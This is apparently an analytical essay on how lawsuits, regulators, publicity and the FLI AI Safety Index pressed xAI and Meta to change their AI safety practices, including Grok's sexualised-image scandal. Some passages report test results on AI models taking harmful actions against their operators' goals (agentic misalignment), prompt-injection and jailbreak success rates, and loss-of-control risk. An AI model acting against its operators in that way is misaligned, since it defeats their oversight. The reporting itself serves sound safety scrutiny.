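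Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. X also announced changes to prevent Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

American officials acted at the same time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* lists the laws he said xAI was breaking, which cover both making such images and helping to make them. State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability* mentions that Arizona's attorney general opened a similar investigation.

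Later in January, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI. They acknowledged that its recent measures "appear to have reduced" the number of sexualised images, but asked how it would prevent any more, remove the existing ones and punish the users responsible. They also wanted X users to be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures. A federal law requiring platforms to remove such images on request was due to become enforceable in May.

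The reduction came within weeks of the launch and is good evidence that outside pressure can change what xAI's products do, as well as what the company publishes about them. Bad publicity, foreign bans and threats of prosecution all came at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Pressure through distributors produced fewer visible results. In January, senators and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available. Apple or Google may have pressed xAI in private.

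### The lawsuits of 2026

On 24 March, Baltimore became the largest city to sue xAI over Grok's images, filing under its consumer protection rules (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*). In June, former employee Devin Kim sued the company over broader safety problems. Kim had worked on post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves, and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

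Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety findings to its leaders. According to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026), Kim says he warned them about discriminatory behaviour and about Grok spreading information on weapons of mass destruction. He mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. xAI and SpaceX had not replied publicly when Mullick wrote. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* dates the filing to a Tuesday, which makes it 9 June, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading.

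On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries under consumer protection law, accusing the companies of presenting their products as safer than they were. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) that the companies knowingly left out "obviously necessary safeguards" and promoted their absence as "spicy mode".

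Virginia makes three more specific allegations, according to Rankin:

- xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.
- Restricting image generation to paying users did not stop the abuse but made it profitable.
- Users could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website after X announced its changes in January.

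New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) emphasises that the state names Musk personally as a defendant. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of adults and children in the state, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state did not say in its announcement when those warnings came.

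In reply to the November suits, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that Grok had no place for it or for explicit images of real people made without their consent. The company said it had promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. Maruf reported in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that xAI had already sued one user in July, alleging that the user had turned ordinary photographs into sexual images of children.

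The three state suits are only days old, and no court has ruled on their claims. xAI has conceded in a statement that people found ways to make such images with Grok. The dispute is over whether the company knowingly built the tool without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. New Mexico's claim that xAI ignored warnings could matter most, because the state can demand internal messages that would help prove or disprove it.

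The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the courts count violations. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico is seeking $5,000. If a court found 10,000 violations in Virginia, the penalty would be $25 million, about 0.1 per cent of the $20 billion that xAI raised in a funding round in January. If it counted one violation for each of a million Virginians with accounts on X, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The states have also asked for the profits from the alleged violations and for orders to change the companies' conduct, which may matter more than the penalties.

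### Which kinds of pressure came before each change

| What xAI changed | Pressure that preceded it | Time taken | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a full framework, August 2025 | Seoul promise, publicity, European law | 102 days past its own deadline | Exempted a coding model a week later |
| Revised the framework, December 2025 | California law | Finished two days before the law took effect | No independent check on compliance |
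| Limited image tools to paying users, January 2026 | Publicity, foreign bans, investigations | Weeks after the launch | Paying users could continue |
| Restricted edits of real people, January 2026 | Publicity, foreign bans, investigations | Weeks after the launch | App and website still allowed them, Virginia alleges |
| Rebuilt the framework on the European code, June 2026 | European law | About eleven months after the obligations began | No numerical limits on acceptable risk |

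Every row includes law or the threat of it, and none includes publicity alone. But Rankin says the Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism, and Virginia also used the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate. Journalists and campaigners may have had more influence by gathering evidence for attorneys general than by embarrassing the company.

Investors had no visible effect. They provided the $20 billion in January while the scandal was growing. Business customers didn't visibly help either, since Nvidia, Databricks and Bain Capital joined xAI's partner network nine months later. But no campaign is known to have asked those three firms to stay away, so this is weak evidence that pressure on buyers would fail. There is also no sign that xAI changed course after it fell from fourth to seventh in the July ranking that Axios reported.

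### Why xAI is a hard target

Musk controls SpaceX, so the other shareholders can't outvote or replace him, and employees have less leverage than they once had at Google. If Kim's account is true, a person who argued for stronger safeguards inside xAI lost his job, which would discourage others from trying. Kim's suit also suggests that Musk may not be the only obstacle, as is usually assumed. If a co-founder blocked safety work, xAI could become easier to persuade after that co-founder leaves, even if Musk doesn't change his mind.

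xAI's brand is a second source of resistance. The company has marketed Grok from the beginning as a chatbot that answers "spicy" questions most others refuse. Anthropic can present a new safeguard as another reason to buy Claude, but xAI may have to explain to some of its users why Grok has become more like its rivals. In Baron and Diermeier's model, this gives xAI a higher η, the company's cost per unit of improvement, so it will accept only a smaller demand.

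How much xAI's brand matters depends on what campaigners demand. Very few people subscribe to Grok for help making nerve gas, and xAI already says that it trains its models to refuse such requests. A demand that it let outsiders test those refusals would therefore not threaten what its customers pay for. Campaigners who care mostly about catastrophic risks should keep that demand separate from arguments about censorship or offensive jokes, where xAI has a commercial reason to resist and a public identity to defend.

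The federal government is also unlikely to help. It relies on SpaceX for rocket launches, and xAI has accepted the Pentagon terms for military use that Anthropic refused. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks to replace them. The new suits rest on general consumer protection laws, so an override aimed at AI laws might not affect them, depending on its wording.

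State officials are much less dependent on Musk. The 35 who signed the January letter came from both parties and, according to the Illinois Attorney General, included New Mexico's attorney general. New Mexico sued more than ten months later. When a state asks for an explanation and later sues, it carries out a threat, which campaign groups often can't afford to do, so xAI should take the next such letter more seriously.

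### Whether the listing and the lawsuits have made it softer

The first argument that xAI has become easier to pressure is that it now has much more to lose. Since June, SpaceX has had to disclose serious legal risks to public investors, and shareholders can sue if they think it misled them. All three states have sued SpaceX as well as its AI and social media subsidiaries, so a chatbot scandal can now cost SpaceX money. Musk's voting control protects him from shareholders but not from New Mexico's lawsuit, which names him personally.

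The suits also make breaking a promise legally riskier. Consumer protection law punishes companies for misleading the public, so an unkept pledge can become evidence against the company that made it. Even a grudging concession from xAI is therefore more useful to campaigners than it looks. But the company's lawyers may respond by promising less, and the missing numbers in the 2026 framework could be an early example.

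Better practices at other developers help the states too. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products to prevent sexualised images and that xAI removed safeguards that were standard in the industry. A court can use the leaders' practices to judge what a responsible company would have done, so those practices can put pressure on a laggard that has no interest in matching them. On this view, improving the leaders first makes a later case against xAI easier to win.

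xAI's conduct since the listing does not yet show that it has softened. It published the new framework 18 days after the shares began trading, but European law explains that better than nervous shareholders do. In July it sued a user, and in November it blamed users again and announced no new safeguard. The most that the evidence supports is that xAI has become more likely to concede when a court or regulator can enforce the demand. It has given no sign of being more responsive to protests, rankings or criticism from its rivals.

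If lawsuits raised the probability of a concession from 0.2 to 0.5, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 1. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the break-even factor is the square root of the ratio of the two companies' odds. An improvement at xAI would then need to be worth twice as much as one at a soft target with odds of 4, instead of four times as much. This would change many groups' choice of target. But the lawsuits would help only with demands they cover, and the state suits are about sexual images. A settlement could completely fix Grok's image tools without changing its safeguards against biological weapons. Kim's suit does mention weapons of mass destruction, but he is asking for damages and a ruling on labour law, not for better tests.

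A group worried about catastrophic risks would therefore do better to bring evidence to attorneys general than to organise a boycott. It could show them where xAI's conduct has differed from its published framework, and suggest that any settlement require outside experts to test new models. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a company of xAI's size can easily ignore. Consumer protection penalties are smaller per violation but could add up to far more if a court counts each user as a separate violation. Grok Code Fast 1 came out too early for SB 53 to cover it, but an attorney general could still argue that xAI deceived the public by promising a limit on dishonest models and then exempting one a week later.

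## Pressing Meta

For most of 2025 Meta looked like a less promising target than xAI. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, which xAI later used as the basis for its own framework. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was also the only big American developer that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2026 Meta answered the survey, overtook xAI in the ranking and published hundreds of pages on the safety of its models. Campaigners need to know why Meta improved, because it will probably respond to more criticism if criticism was the cause, but may not if the cause was a new law.

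### What Meta changed in 2025 and 2026

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's, and explicitly linked it to the promise it had made at Seoul. On 18 July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign the European code, which helps companies follow the AI Act. He objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that he said went far beyond the Act (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would sign (Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*). Meta's refusal left campaigners with fewer promises to hold it to, but the Act still applies to the company.

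That summer Mark Zuckerberg also signalled more caution about open models, as The Decoder reported. Meta had let anyone download its earlier Llama models, but its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it launched on 8 April 2026. People could use it only through Meta.

On the day of the launch, Meta also replaced its framework, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows that it tightened some rules and loosened others:

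| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a "high" or "critical" model | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Response to a "critical" model | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to a "high" model | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
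| Named decision-makers | None | Chief AI officer, director of alignment and risk |
| Public safety reports | No set requirements | One for each major release |

The new test largely closes the loophole that let Meta place a model below a threshold because a rival's model was equally capable. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risks before safeguards and could not rule out the same rating for hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on the biology tests and much better on the hacking ones. Under the old wording, Meta could have argued for a lower rating because attackers already had GPT-5.5.

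But Meta also gave up its clearest promise, which was to stop if a model was rated "critical". It may now continue if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Meta's own staff make that judgement, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want the company to add some way of auditing the framework.

Some of the new limits are also very loose. For example, Meta says a model with certain abilities should score at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions when its goals conflict with its operators'. Meta's July report gives the first Muse Spark a score of 47.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it released the model, so it probably knew roughly how the model would score. Muse Spark 1.1 improved to 1.1%, but Meta could lose most of that improvement without breaking its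 own rule.

Meta has published safety reports fairly consistently for its closed models. It announced one when it launched Muse Spark, although AI CERTs' *Meta AI debuts Muse Spark frontier model* says the 158-page document was published weeks later. It also published reports on a version that reasons for longer and on Muse Spark 1.1, the second of which is more than a hundred pages long. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but held back the most powerful reasoning setting until it finished further safety tests, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

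In October Meta returned to open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a large model that can run on two desktop computers. Meta had given the model extra safety training and published some test results, but promised the full evaluation report "soon". Three days earlier, Meta had launched its most capable models, the Muse Wonder series, through its own service.

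A late report matters more for an open model, which Meta cannot recall. One safeguard Meta described for Muse Spark 1.1 was looking for long-term patterns in what users do, which Meta can't do when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Under its April framework, Meta must update a report "promptly" when it opens a closed model, but it doesn't have to publish the update before opening the model.

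### The chatbot rules for children

The best-documented case of Meta backing down after public exposure involves an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could say. Reuters obtained it and found that it allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, produce false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people (Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025)).

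Reuters questioned Meta about the document in early August 2025. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, as Global News reported. Reuters published its story on 14 August. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the company had not revised other passages the news agency had asked about.

On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about the safety of children. Four days later Meta told TechCrunch that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have romantic conversations with them. On 8 September Senator Markey's office (2025) sent Zuckerberg questions, including how Meta had approved the document and whether the staff who tested its chatbots for weaknesses had used it.

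Meta removed the passages before the story appeared and before either letter, so the reporters' questions were almost certainly the cause. The cause of the promise to retrain the chatbots is less clear, because the publicity and the pressure from the attorneys general came so close together. That promise was the more important concession, because deleting passages from a rulebook does not change a chatbot that Meta has already trained.

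The case shows that Meta can respond within days when a practice is indefensible and Meta loses little by dropping it. No important product depended on chatbots flirting with children. Meta would lose far more by delaying a model, and few newspapers would give a demand for a delay the same attention.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the document. If campaigners had asked Meta to set up an internal review, they would have been asking for something the company already had. It would have been better to ask Meta to publish the rules.

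### Why Meta's safety practices improved

Exposure explains the changes to the chatbot rules much better than the new framework. Most of the April changes concern biological weapons and loss of control, which Reuters had not written about. Safety researchers had criticised Meta's framework, but their criticism reached a much smaller audience.

Shareholders are an unlikely cause of change at Meta, since they cannot outvote Zuckerberg. Whistleblowers have met resistance. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In April, Meta promised to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, but all reports will eventually reach the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, whose decisions employees would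 be most likely to complain about.

Law is a stronger explanation, because Meta's framework borrows legal wording. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Meta now uses the same figure. SB 53 also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and Meta repeats that phrase. Meta promises to review its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The European code that Meta refused to sign contains almost the same sentence.

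But the same laws apply to xAI, which released Grok 4.5 the same week that Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 with its long report. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that the Midas Project argued xAI may have broken SB 53 by not publishing the required transparency report. So the law alone can't explain why Meta published as much as it did.

New leadership may explain some of the difference. Meta recruited Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, from the data company Scale AI and reorganised its AI research under him in August 2025 (Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*). Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which Scale AI had helped to develop (the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*). This suggests that Wang's team brought some testing methods from Scale AI. However, Wang is responsible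 for building the models and also has the final say on whether they are safe to release. If the improvement depends mainly on him, it could disappear when he leaves or prioritises a deadline over safety.

The move to closed models also gave Meta a commercial reason to improve. Muse Spark 1.1 was the first Muse model that outside developers could build into their own products. Those developers need a model that does not obey malicious instructions hidden in an email or a web page. On one test of such attacks, the success rate fell from 11.9% for the first Muse Spark to 0.7% for version 1.1. On a test of attempts to talk the model into answering forbidden requests, the rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. Meta's new customers would have wanted at least the first of these improvements even if nobody had campaigned for it.

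Meta may also have been matching its competitors. It calls its safety reports "preparedness" reports and has promised a "model spec", both OpenAI's terms. But employees who move between companies take their vocabulary with them, so this is weaker evidence than the borrowed legal wording.

All these changes came within about a year, which makes them very hard to separate. Better evidence would be:

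- **For law:** whether Meta keeps publishing such detailed reports if Congress overrides California's law.
- **For leadership:** whether Meta began drafting the April framework before Wang arrived, and whether its practices survive his departure.
- **For closed models:** whether Meta reports as fully and promptly on open models as on closed ones. The missing report on Muse Spark Open suggests that it may not, but that is only one release.
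- **For outside pressure:** whether Meta fixes the particular faults that critics identify. In July the Future of Life Institute asked for measurable thresholds, audits and better treatment of whistleblowers. Meta has since renamed its framework again, so campaigners can check whether it changed any of these.

On present evidence, law probably explains most of what the new framework covers, while Wang's arrival and the new customers better explain why Meta does more testing than xAI. Outside pressure clearly changed the rules for children, but there is little sign that it changed how Meta handles catastrophic risks, except perhaps by helping to bring about the laws.

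### Meta and xAI as targets

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Listed; Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Part of SpaceX, which is listed; Musk controls it |
| Advertisers | Provide most of the company's income | Matter to X, but SpaceX has other large businesses |
| Regulators | European law, California's law, questions from senators and attorneys general | The same laws, foreign bans, lawsuits by three states |
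| Earlier promises | Signed at Seoul; refused the European code | Signed at Seoul; built its latest framework on the European code |
| Response to exposure | Removed the worst chatbot rules before publication | Restricted its image tools after weeks of scandal, then blamed users |
| Recent safety reporting | Long reports, though some arrive late | Accused of omitting a report that the law requires |

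Ownership is the least useful row for choosing between Meta and xAI, because a single founder controls each company, yet they have behaved quite differently. Earlier promises are not a much better guide, since Meta rejected the European code but still disclosed more about its models than xAI did.

Advertising probably matters more, but only for some demands. A scandal about children threatens Meta's main business, because advertisers don't want their brands associated with it. Very few advertisers have an opinion on how Meta tests its models for biological weapons risks. A group worried about catastrophic risks therefore can't assume that Meta will give way as quickly as it did over the chatbot rules.

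Meta and xAI are both laggards, but they are different kinds of target. Meta gives way fairly easily when asked to publish something or to drop a practice it can't defend in public. xAI has given way mainly when a government could force it to. The two look much more alike when a demand would give outsiders power over the company. Meta has refused the European code, has no audit of its framework and still enforces an agreement that keeps a critic quiet.

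A group that presses Meta should therefore start with disclosure. It could ask Meta to publish the full evaluation report for every open model before releasing the weights. Meta already writes these reports, so publishing them first would delay each release by perhaps a few weeks. Anyone could check whether Meta had complied.

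## Using public rankings to make developers compete on safety

Meta ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2025, answered it in 2026 and rose two places in the institute's ranking. The institute publishes this ranking, the AI Safety Index, hoping to produce such changes. The index is a *benchmark index*, a recurring public ranking of companies by their conduct, meant to make them compete. A campaign usually presses one company, whereas an index puts some pressure on every company it covers. If that pressure were strong enough, campaigners would have little need to choose between targets such as Anthropic and xAI.

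### How an index works and where it can fail

The organisers of an index choose indicators, gather evidence about each company, invite the companies to reply, grade them, publish the grades and repeat the process for the next edition. A company that dislikes its grade has until then to improve, and its rivals have to improve too if they want to stay ahead, but any step in this process can go wrong.

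Organisers of public rankings can only grade what they can observe. The Future of Life Institute leaves investment in protecting model weights out of its grades because developers rarely disclose it. A developer that cared only about its grade would therefore improve its whistleblowing policy before investing more in protecting its weights. The institute also can't check most of what developers say, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

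Inviting companies to reply brings in more evidence, but a company with good private practices that doesn't reply looks much like one with bad practices. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lowered a company's grade by one step in one of six areas if it didn't engage with the survey. This took at most about 0.07 points off an overall score that runs from 0 to 4.3, so a busy company had little reason to reply.

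A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each area, with each expert deciding how much each indicator matters. The lack of fixed weights makes the system harder to game, but it also keeps companies from working out how much a particular improvement would raise their grades. The grades also depend on who is on the panel. If one of four experts is replaced by someone who grades a company a full letter lower, the company's average in that area falls by 0.25 points even if its practices haven't changed.

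Even accurate grades work only if they reach people who can reward or punish the companies, such as customers, recruits or investors. If the organisers change the indicators or the panel between editions, it is hard to tell whether a company has improved or the test has become easier. But if they never change the test, it won't measure new dangers.

### How companies in other industries respond to ratings

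The magazine U.S. News has long ranked American law schools. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, summarize earlier researchers' interviews with the schools' administrators and others. The schools denounced the ranking at first, but because future students and employers used it, the schools began doing whatever would raise their position, even when the benefit to students was unclear.

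Research on pollution gives better evidence of cause and effect. KLD Research and Analytics rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid socially irresponsible ones. In 2001 it began rating all the companies in an index of 1,000 large American firms, and in 2003 it added an index of 2,000 smaller ones. Because KLD chose companies by size rather than by how much they polluted, researchers could compare newly rated companies with unrated ones without worrying that only the cleanest had asked for a rating.

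In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or had a lot to gain. They found that newly rated companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none.

Sharkey and Bromley examined whether companies also respond when their competitors receive ratings. They followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004 and identified each firm's competitors by comparing product descriptions in companies' annual filings. They tested whether a firm's emissions were lower in years when a larger share of its competitors received ratings. They controlled for the firm's size, its number of plants and its competitors' earlier emissions.

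Firms often cut their emissions when more of their competitors had ratings. Their response depended on whether they had a rating, whether it was good and, in many cases, how much competition and regulation they faced. Sharkey and Bromley suggest, among other reasons, that ratings show firms whom to copy and that unrated firms may cut emissions because they expect a rating soon.

Among rated firms, emissions fell by 66.7% on the study's logarithmic scale between 2001 and 2004, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of the ratings. Emissions were falling across the whole sample, and the arrival of smaller firms in 2003 probably lowered the average.

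The firms' emissions fell, and so did the share of rated firms with a good rating, from 11.5% to 4.7%. This suggests the firms did more than improve their image, which should have raised their ratings and left their emissions unchanged.

It is harder for an AI index to change companies' behavior than it was for KLD's ratings. American factories must report their toxic emissions in pounds and can be fined for misreporting them, whereas AI developers mostly choose what to disclose. KLD's ratings also had a ready audience in investors. Many of the factories' improvements were cheap or even saved money, such as wasting less copper when cutting wire. By analogy, a safety ranking should work best on practices that are cheap and visible.

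### The AI Safety Index from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions. At the start of December 2026, it still listed the July edition as its latest. The table shows each developer's grade and score, and whether it answered the survey.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67), replied | C+ (2.66), replied |
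| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10), replied | C+ (2.31), replied | C (2.28), replied |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08), replied | C (2.01), replied |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32), replied |
| Z.ai | D (1.11), replied | F (0.62), replied | D (1.12), replied | D- (0.88), replied |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75), replied | D (1.23), replied | D (1.17), replied | F (0.65) |
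| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Six developers appear in all four editions. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.74 over the first year and then fell to 1.63. The leaders made nearly all the progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gained 0.65 points on average between the first edition and the fourth, while Meta, Z.ai and xAI gained 0.11.

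This is the opposite of what Chatterji and Toffel found among polluters, where the firms with poor ratings improved most. The developers at the bottom may care less about their grades, or Anthropic and its closest rivals may have already been spending more on safety for other reasons and would have pulled ahead anyway. The Index covers every developer the institute wants a response from, so it has no unrated group to help separate the two explanations.

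### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

In December 2025 xAI, Z.ai and Meta held fourth to sixth place, separated by only 0.07 points. By July Meta had gained 0.22 points, Z.ai had lost 0.24 and xAI had lost 0.52. Meta would have moved up to fourth even if its score had stayed the same, because the two developers just above it both fell below its old score. But Meta deserves some credit, since it was the only developer whose score rose between those two editions.

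Meta's grade improved in four of the six areas. The reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing and a better account of how its models could cause a catastrophe. It also pays people who find flaws relevant to catastrophic risks. The reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after its leadership changed. Its grade fell only for current harms, where one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict.

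The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research. xAI had no procedure for deciding about release when a model crossed a threshold, and the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images probably explains little of the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms.

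xAI's steepest falls were in governance, from D to F, and in information sharing, from C to D. These are also the areas where ignoring the survey does the most damage. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing, which counts towards governance, and answering the survey is itself an indicator of information sharing. xAI had answered the first three surveys but not the fourth. Some of its fall may therefore reflect how much the reviewers could see and not how the company behaves. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a few weeks before xAI published its rebuilt framework.

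Changes in method make the longer trends less certain:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |

For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack and added three indicators for signing voluntary commitments. It also gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese developers only by American and European habits. In July 2026 it added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Two reviewers left and one joined.

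DeepSeek's scores give a rough idea of how much a score can move when little seems to have changed. The company has never answered the survey or published a safety framework, yet its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. The December reviewers had praised practices that Chinese law requires, and the institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks, but these hardly seem enough to explain such large changes. xAI's score fell by about as much as DeepSeek's, so the fall alone is weak evidence that xAI's conduct got worse.

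Letter grades can mislead even more than scores. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in July after its score fell by 0.03 points. The institute's report also lists the same score as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

### Stanford's index of transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and their colleagues publish, has a narrower purpose. It scores developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about their models, such as their training data and how people use them. Bommasani and colleagues gave ten developers an average score of 37 in October 2023, and seven months later the average for fourteen developers was 58.

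For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about themselves instead of relying only on public information. The average developer disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for most of the increase. So developers will reveal a good deal when somebody asks them specific questions and publishes the answers.

After that improvement, the average fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But if the index had made companies compete hard on transparency, the average should have been higher.

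### Whether rankings change what developers do

Max Tegmark told Axios in July that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, whereas at first there had been little or no interest. He is in a position to know what companies tell the institute, but he has a stake in the Index's success, and outsiders can't check what happened in those discussions.

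The replies are some evidence for his view. In 2024 OpenAI refused to take part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the institute to information they had already published. OpenAI answered the next survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the one after that, and Meta answered the fourth. This looks like a small cascade, in which the developers that stayed silent became more conspicuous as their rivals replied.

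Developers may have replied to the second survey simply because it was much less work, with 34 questions instead of the first survey's 85. The institute's publicity has also made participation look newer than it was. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five companies had taken part "for the first time", but xAI and Z.ai had answered the original survey. The share of developers that replied fell slightly between the last two editions, from five out of eight to five out of nine.

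All five developers that replied to the survey in July 2026 ranked above the four that didn't. Ignoring the survey lowers a company's grade a little, but not enough to explain gaps as large as the one between Meta and Mistral. Developers with little to report probably have less reason to reply. If so, the survey yields less information about the developers that outsiders most need to know about.

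Whether developers do what the Index asks is a better test than whether they fill in a form. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed improvements that each company could make with fairly modest effort. Four of these requests are easy to check against what had happened by June 2026:

| Request in July 2025 | Developers | What they had done by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic published a partial one |
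| Publish or strengthen a safety framework | xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | xAI published a full version |
| Do more risk testing and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta did much more; the reviewers still found large gaps at the others |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling superhuman AI | All seven | None had a plan that the reviewers found credible |

Three of the 18 requests got a substantial response, and new laws could at least partly explain all three. Anthropic's response is the most promising sign of the Index's influence, because the company told the institute's researchers about its plans while answering their survey. The Index may have contributed to all three responses, but developers with no other reason to act did little of what it requested.

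The Index's treatment of weakened pledges is even more awkward. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Meta also weakened its pledge to stop, and its framework grade rose from D+ to C-. Google DeepMind's framework grade fell slightly, and OpenAI's stayed the same.

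These grades may be fair, because the new frameworks contain more detail and Anthropic's now provides for outside review. But a developer reading the results would learn that it can give up its most demanding promise, add some useful procedures and get a higher grade. Any index that averages many things has this problem, because a company can make up for breaking one promise by scoring well elsewhere. A campaign can avoid it by treating that promise as essential.

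The people who run the Index don't claim that a ranking is enough. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, as calling corporate self-governance "in itself inadequate". Tegmark again called for binding standards.

### Objections to how the Index grades

Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open models. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a danger. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators. One, for instance, rewards developers for stopping customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once anyone can download it.

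The openness of Mistral's models can't explain most of its result. Mistral also got an F for its safety framework and for governance, and a company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open. Z.ai releases open models too, and its score was more than twice Mistral's. Mistral's point about customers' own controls also applies better to a bank with a security team than to a criminal, who would leave the controls out.

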